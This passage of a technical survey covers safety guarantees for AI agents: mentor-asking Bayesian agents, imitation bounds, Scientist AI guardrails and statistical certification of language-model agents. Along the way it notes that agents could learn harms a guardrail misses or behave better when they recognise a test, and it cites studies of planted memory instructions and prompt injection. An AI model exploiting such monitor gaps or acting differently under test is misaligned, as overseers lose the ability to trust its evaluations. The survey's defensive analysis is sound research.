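Cohen and Hutter also proved that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance of asking for help tends to zero, but they gave no time bound for either. The probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 1 as β does, provided a computer can recognise such actions within the limits.

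The agent does more than copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives only 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, no matter how pessimistic it is.

### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applied the idea to imitating a demonstrator in an environment that never restarts. Earlier theory, including the work on behaviour cloning and DAgger, let the learner start each episode afresh. Here the hypotheses are about the demonstrator's policy. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one hypothesis gives left and right probabilities of 70% and 30% and another gives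 50% each, the imitator goes left with probability 50%, goes right with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%.

Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, A the number of possible actions and c the same kind of cut-off as before. Define s = A(24/w + 12)/c³. The five theorems are:

- The expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is at most s.
- The true policy stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − c/w.
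- If c < w, and given that the true policy stays in the set, add up the differences between the imitator's and demonstrator's action probabilities at each step. The expected sum of the cubes of these totals is at most s/(1 − c/w).
- Suppose also that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. Given that the true policy stays in the set, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from the imitator's histories to the demonstrator's over t steps is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3)/(1 − c/w)² − log(1 − c/w).
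- Under the same condition on reactions, let b be the probability of a bad event within t steps if the demonstrator chooses every action. With the imitator, the probability that this event happens and the true policy stays in the set is at most t²s / [log(t²s/(27b)) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3)s^(1/3)/(3b^(1/3)))]³.

The last bound tends to zero as b does, but extremely slowly. For w = 1/1,000, c = 1/100,000 and two actions, s is about 5 × 10^19. To keep the bound below 1% for a single step, b must be below about 10^(−7,000,000). The theorem is therefore informative about things the demonstrator would never do, but not about ordinary rare accidents. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved.

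In their simulation, the imitator needed far less help than the bound allows. It learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, using 531,441 hypotheses about the demonstrator's habits and c = 10^(−14). Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit in 20 runs. For these settings, the first theorem allows a sum of about 10^50. But the hypotheses included the true policy by design and were simple enough for the imitator to distinguish quickly.

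In later work, an agent decides when to ask for help based on how familiar its state is, instead of a list of hypotheses. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone only if its current state is close to relevant states where it has already asked for help. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. Because the damage is permanent, the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor has to shrink towards zero, not just its average shortfall per step.

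*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can explore safely enough to learn. Neither method needs a true hypothesis, but both again rely on a form of resemblance between new states and familiar ones.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for systems with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. In the Bayesian oracle, the weighted hypotheses are the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the worst-case check is the verifier.

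*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a similar guardrail as part of a system called Scientist AI. The guardrail would block an action if a violation were too probable under any plausible reading of the safety specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing quantitative methods couldn't give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

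*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the Scientist AI. A neural network estimates the probability of harm, p, averaged over the hypotheses instead of taking the worst case. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1−p), by too much.

Suppose a hypothesis with weight 1/1,000 predicts certain disaster if the system answers, while the others predict no change. If the risk without an answer is one in a million, answering raises the log-odds of disaster by 6.9, which would exceed most reasonable thresholds. If the risk without an answer is 1%, answering raises them by only 0.1, and the guardrail may release the answer. The 2024 worst-case guardrail would block it in both cases.

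### If the truth is not on the list

The bounds offer no protection if the true hypothesis is missing from the agent's list. Suppose heads means harm and the coin is fair, but the list contains only a 60% and a 40% chance of heads, with equal weights. Once there have been 29 more tails than heads, the weight of the 60% hypothesis falls below 1/100,000. The guardrail then reports a risk of at most 40%, although the true risk is 50%. A fair coin will eventually produce such a lead. The assumption that the list contains the true hypothesis can't be proved from data, and neither can the assumptions about the kernel and its norm in safe exploration.

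One way to make the list more likely to include the true hypothesis is to make it enormous. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2026 that a list of all computer programs should contain the truth or something equivalent, because programs can express every known scientific model. But the weights must add up to 1, so a longer list leaves less for each hypothesis. If the prior halves with each extra bit of program length, a 1,000-bit program gets a weight of about 10^(−301), and the agent must take into account hypotheses a hundred times less probable than that.

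Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first and treating the resulting weights as the new prior. If each observation eliminated half the remaining weight, about 990 observations would raise the true hypothesis's weight from 10^(−301) to 1/1,000. If most rival hypotheses differ from the true one only in rare situations, it would take much longer.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings no computable model will match a real demonstrator exactly. They suspect that a close approximation would be enough if it also made bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved this.

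### Posteriors that a network has to learn

An agent can exactly update the weights of 1,024 hypotheses, but not the weights of all programs. Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because the guardrail depends on improbable hypotheses, which samples rarely include. An agent would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding a hypothesis with a weight of 1/100,000. Bengio and colleagues consider the set of plausible hypotheses much harder to approximate than the posterior.

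One proposal is to train a neural network to estimate the posterior, so that the heavy computation happens in advance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that such a network can learn from examples generated by its own model of the world, so more computation can improve it without more real data. It also acknowledges that training may miss an entire region of plausible hypotheses, and a worst-case check can't account for a hypothesis the network never finds.

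A learned estimate also brings back the problem of shifting data. The accuracy argument in the 2026 paper assumes that the network's errors become rare among the queries it receives in deployment, but any network with finite training may be overconfident about unusual queries. An agent that searches for actions with a low estimated risk will tend to find those errors. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem.

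The 2026 paper's main safety theorem concerns a narrower danger, that training produces a network whose errors combine to cause harm. It calls a network dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when the possible networks are grouped by their training loss before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a group.

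Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because training never rewards a network for the consequences of its answers. But in practice nobody can calculate either number directly. Testers could refute a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous networks, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The theorem also measures harm according to the exact posterior, not the true world, so it gives no protection against a real hazard that looks improbable given the data.

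### When the definition of harm is wrong

Even a perfect posterior can't be used to determine what counts as harm if the data don't distinguish between its possible meanings. Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis about when harm happens with one about when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. If the sensor fails, the evidence starts to favour the hypothesis about the sensor, which is the wrong one.

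A worst-case guardrail can help here because, with a low enough cut-off, it is likely to use both hypotheses until the first failure. If the correct hypothesis counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. A guardrail that used only the more probable hypothesis might allow it.

Checking several readings of a written rule gives similar protection only if one of them is right. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that their definition can be imperfect because it is used only in the guardrail and the safety analysis, not to train the network. Any agent that proposes actions to the guardrail could still learn which harms the definition leaves out.

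## Long tasks and rare failures in language-model agents

Nobody can write a list of hypotheses that is certain to contain the truth about a large language model and its users, so most certificates for language-model agents rely on counting outcomes on test tasks instead. Such an agent reads a request, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the result and chooses the next action. One task can take hundreds of steps, and the worst failures, such as sending money to a stranger, may happen only once in many thousands of tasks.

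### Task length

If each step is safe with probability 99% and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps are all safe is 0.99^100, or 37%.

| Safe steps | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real steps are rarely independent, so the failure rate per step determines very little about how many tasks succeed. At a failure rate of 1% per step, a 100-step task contains one failure on average. The share of tasks that succeed could then be anywhere from 0%, if every task contained exactly one failure, to 99%, if 1% of tasks failed at every step and the rest never failed.

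*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that applying conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run. The union bound can provide one, but dividing a 10% error tolerance evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.1% for each step, which requires at least 999 calibration cases. This guarantee also requires the inputs at every step to resemble the calibration data, but the agent's earlier actions partly determine those inputs.

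### Scoring a whole task at once

The alternative is to treat a task as a single calibration case. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for a robot planner called KnowNo. At each step, a language model proposes four actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps the options above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

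To set the threshold, the engineers record tasks in which every action was correct and, for each one, find the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option at any step. If the correct options in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the task's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the conformal threshold for these scores is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. It keeps the correct option at every step exactly when the lowest of the correct options' probabilities is at least 0.2, so the coverage of whole tasks still holds when the robot selects options one step at a time, without knowing its future inputs.

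With a 10% tolerance, nine recorded tasks are enough for a finite threshold, however long the tasks are. But if the steps were independent, the robot would have to keep the correct option at about 99.9% of steps to cover 90% of 100-step tasks. It would therefore have to keep more options and ask for help more often than on shorter tasks.

### How help affects later inputs

A person's choice determines the robot's next action, and so what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues deal with this by considering three cases at each step:

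- The set contains only the correct option, and the robot carries it out.
- The set contains the correct option and others, and the person picks the correct one.
- The set does not contain the correct option, and the task counts as a failure.

In the first two cases the robot takes the same action as in the calibration recordings, so its next input comes from the same distribution. It can leave that distribution only through the third case, and the threshold limits the probability of that case. Ross and Bagnell's analysis of behaviour cloning uses the same fact about the time before a learner's first mistake.

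The argument requires the next input to depend on which action the robot took, not on who chose it. If the software added the person's reply to the model's instructions, the calibration recordings would need to contain such replies too. The guarantee also doesn't limit the damage in the third case. Once the robot makes a mistake, its later prediction sets have no guaranteed coverage.

When a task has several acceptable actions, another condition is that the person must pick the one the model ranks highest, because the calibration follows that option. For example, if a user wants any soda, both the Coke and the Sprite are correct, but they lead to different later inputs. Ren and colleagues present the options in ranked order so that the person can pick the right one.

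In one experiment with a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's partly unstated tastes. Over 50 trials, KnowNo chose correct plans in 76% and completed the task in 74%, compared with 41% and 38% without help. It asked for help in 92% of the trials. In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, 87% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The certificate covers the choice of actions and assumes the robot can carry them out.

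The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are less reliable, but the robot then needs more help. In the kitchen tasks, planning with GPT-3.5 also met the target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. The guarantee assumes that people answer correctly and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the 400 calibration tasks. If the robot's success leads users to give it harder tasks, the calibration data no longer represent the tasks it faces.

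### The rule of three

The earlier bound for fresh runs of a frozen policy also applies to whole tasks. After n independent tasks without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tasks without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. At ten minutes per task, three million tasks take 57 years of running time, or three weeks with 1,000 copies running in parallel. A single failure among the n tasks raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

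An agent that completes a test without failing can still fail many times in use. For example, an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks on average has a 74% chance of completing a 300-task test without a failure. If users then give it a million tasks, it will fail about 1,000 times.

The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If a checker misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. This matters when another language model does the checking, as in the experiment with medical answers described earlier.

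Certifying a changed policy from the old policy's runs takes even more tests. Suppose no complete run is more than w times as probable under the new policy as under the old one. The new failure rate is then at most w times the old rate, and the bound rises from 3/n to 3w/n. For w = 5, certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes 1,500 old runs instead of 300. If the ratio can reach 1.1 at each step, w can reach 117 after 50 steps, which requires about 35,000 runs. After 100 steps, it takes about four million. These are worst cases, but they arise because the ratios multiply across steps, which also reduces the effective sample size in reweighting.

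Strict limits are also very sensitive to small changes in the data distribution. If all we know about a change is its total variation distance, we have to add that distance to the bound. If the limit is one in a million, a distance of 0.0001 adds 100 times the limit.

Testers can need far fewer runs if they know where failures happen. Suppose an agent can leak a password only when a web page contains hidden instructions, and one task in 1,000 involves such a page. Three thousand tests on such pages without a leak give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the leak rate for those tasks, and therefore one in a million for all tasks. This assumes that leaks happen nowhere else and that pages with hidden instructions don't become more common in the agent's tasks. An agent that starts visiting less reputable websites may encounter them more often.

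### Certificates for models and agents

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a certificate that needs only 50 to 100 human checks. The user asks a system each question ten times and takes the most frequent answer, which a person marks right or wrong. The "reliability level" is the number of right answers divided by one more than the number of answers checked. With 47 right out of 50, it is 47/51, or 92%.

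Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a lower bound on the system's accuracy on new questions, but this holds only on average. The conformal theorem requires the tolerance to be chosen in advance, whereas the reliability level depends on the results. A system that is right 90% of the time would get a reliability level above 90% on about 43% of batches of 50 questions. If a system answers 47 of 50 questions correctly, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its accuracy is at least 85%.

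The experiments used 82 to 500 calibration questions per benchmark. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, had a level of 94.6% on school mathematics and 69.9% on programming. Mouzouni also built prediction sets from the model's most frequent answers, with a coverage target of 90%. GPT-4.1's sets missed that target on three of five benchmarks, with coverage of only 70.7% on programming. The theorem requires sets that can contain every possible answer, but these contained only answers the model had given, and for 27% of the programming problems, none of GPT-4.1's 20 attempts worked.

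Mouzouni kept the model, its settings and the pool of questions fixed and sent each question as a separate request, so no answer could affect a later question. Mouzouni leaves multi-turn agents to future work.

Bai and Jin tested their selective method, which accepts a model's output only when an e-value is high enough, on chest X-ray reports. An automatic labeller compared each report with an expert's on 14 findings. With 100 calibration cases, the method's average error over 100 random splits was close to the chosen limit. The model and the image archive were fixed, so releasing a report could not affect later images. In a hospital, a reassuring report could, for example, lead doctors to order fewer follow-up scans.

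Bai and Jin also tested a shift in inputs, using drug candidates whose molecular weights differed from those in the calibration data. The method still controlled the risk when it used estimated likelihood ratios, although the guarantee then holds only in the limit of large samples. The researchers imposed this shift rather than letting it arise from the model's choices.

In *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, Zhang and Kang studied complete agents, running Claude Code on programming problems and ChatGPT-Agent on web browsing tasks. The agents and the task collections were fixed. A browsing agent's actions could change what it saw next within a task, but not which task came next. Zhang and Kang acknowledge that bounds based on independent samples become less reliable in conversations and tool-use loops.

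Their reported bounds should be treated with caution. For 1,200 programming problems with 14.2% unsafe results, their formula based on Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 18%, but they report 17.1%. They also report a conformal bound of 15.4%, which is impossible under their formula because it takes the 95th percentile of outcomes labelled 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe), and that percentile is 1 whenever more than 5% are unsafe. The failure rate is the average of these outcomes, so limiting it requires a bound on the average rather than a conformal threshold, which limits only the next outcome.

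A correct average failure rate can still hide the failures that matter. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) considers the separate fields of a tool call. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient. Suppose 2% of an agent's calls are payments, and a fifth of those go to the wrong account. If nothing else fails, the overall failure rate is 0.4%, so a certificate with a limit of 1% is correct but useless to anyone making a payment.

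Rahman and colleagues therefore give each kind of field its own threshold and risk limit. They tested this with six language models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in text that agents read. Their method stayed within these limits more consistently than the alternatives, including under adaptive attacks. The formal guarantee requires exchangeable data, or recalibration after a change, and enough data for each kind of field. If payments make up 2% of calls, collecting 300 payments takes about 15,000 ordinary calls.

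*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies risk control to complete agent runs, combining the risks from retrieved documents, tool use, weak evidence and the final answer. It also monitors for drift and reports the effective sample size. A complete run is a better unit for a long task than a single step, but new tools or documents can still make old runs unrepresentative of new ones.

### Recalibrating safety classifiers

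Many companies place a safety classifier, a model that flags harmful text, between users and a language model. When the kind of text it receives changes, the classifier's error bound may fail without anyone noticing, because correct labels rarely arrive in real time. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether software could detect such changes and recalibrate without new labels.

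The detection experiment had 800 configurations, made up of 20 random repetitions of each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window lengths. A monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample. In 86.8% of the configurations, it raised an alarm after the change and no alarm on an unchanged control stream. With the shorter window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The monitor eventually detected every change, so the remaining failures were all false alarms.

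These changes were unusually easy to see because mostly harmful prompts suddenly replaced harmless ones. When Leong fed one classifier harmless prompts from several sources, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. A company would therefore have to set its alarm threshold using traffic as varied as its own.

Recalibration was harder. After an alarm, the software trained a simple model to tell new prompts from old ones, used it to estimate likelihood ratios, and reweighted the calibration data with those ratios. For three of the four classifiers, this failed without warning. The simple model used hundreds or thousands of numerical features per prompt and could separate old from new perfectly, so every old prompt got the smallest permitted weight. Equal weights are the same as no reweighting, but they gave the highest possible effective sample size, 300 out of 300, which would usually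 reassure an engineer.

Compressing the features to 32 numbers raised coverage for the classifier Llama Guard from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the 90% target, when the new prompts were real attempts to bypass safety rules. Leong did not repeat this test for the other kinds of change, and no theorem covers it. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the link between inputs and outcomes changed along with the inputs.

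The classifiers and the streams of prompts were fixed in advance, so blocking one prompt had no effect on the next. Real users may rephrase a request after a refusal, so the classifier's decisions can affect its later inputs. This experiment did not test that case.

### What moves the distribution in practice

Retraining changes the policy directly. A language model gives a probability for each word it writes, so engineers could in principle use likelihood ratios to compare the old and new versions. But a run may contain thousands of words, and multiplying that many ratios can make the estimate too noisy to use. Even a change of settings can matter. Mouzouni found that GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-4.1 on all five benchmarks when it ran without extended thinking, and concluded that a reliability level applies to a model and its configuration together. Testing the new version afresh is usually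 the only practical solution.

Reweighting is harder when an agent gains new tools, because the old version could not use them. For example, an agent that could only draft emails produces no data on what happens when it can send them.

An agent with memory can change even when its model does not. If each of 300 tests starts with an empty memory, the result applies to an agent with an empty memory, not to one that has collected notes for six months. Leong cites companion experiments in which models followed instructions planted in their memory in between zero and ten of ten runs, depending on the model and the trigger. If the tests instead share one memory, a single bad note can affect all of them, so 300 such tests may provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones. To certify six months of use, engineers would have to treat each six-month history as one trial.

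Users also adapt to the agent. If a coding agent fails on 1% of 20-step tasks, its users may start giving it 200-step tasks. If each step carries the same independent risk as before, the failure rate rises to almost 10%. A limit on how strongly users respond could support a safety margin, as in the earlier work on carrying bounds between policies, but someone would have to measure that response.

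When agents read one another's output, their failures can coincide. If ten agents each fail independently on 1% of tasks, the chance that all ten fail on the same task is 10^(−20). If they all rely on a shared document that is wrong for 1% of tasks, that chance is 1%. Testing each agent separately can't distinguish these cases, so the group has to be tested together, with each run of all ten agents counting as one trial.

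### A release check

A company has good reason to use these certificates before a release. A test of 300 independent tasks requires no access to the model's inner workings. If the company allows no failures, an agent that fails 2% of tasks passes the test only 0.2% of the time. The count is valid even if the agent influences its own later steps, as long as the policy is frozen and each run starts fresh. The company also has to define failure in advance.

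The certificate covers only tasks like those in the test. Mouzouni notes that public benchmarks may appear in a model's training data, so the resulting levels may not transfer to new work. An agent that behaved better whenever it could recognise a test would cause the same problem. Choosing among versions can also weaken the result. A company that tests 20 versions and releases any that passes needs about 600 tasks per version, instead of 300, to certify a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. If the company fixes a failure and reruns the same tasks, the data are no longer fresh.

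The check is still useful, but the objection limits what a company can claim from it. A test with no failures on 300 tasks sampled from real requests is strong evidence that the tested version doesn't fail often. It is almost no evidence about a disaster that happens once in a million tasks, or about what the agent will do with tools it didn't have during the test. A company can gather more evidence by releasing the agent to a few users first and monitoring its failures with a confidence sequence. This is sensible for failures that do little harm, but the company may learn little about the risk of a disaster until one happens.
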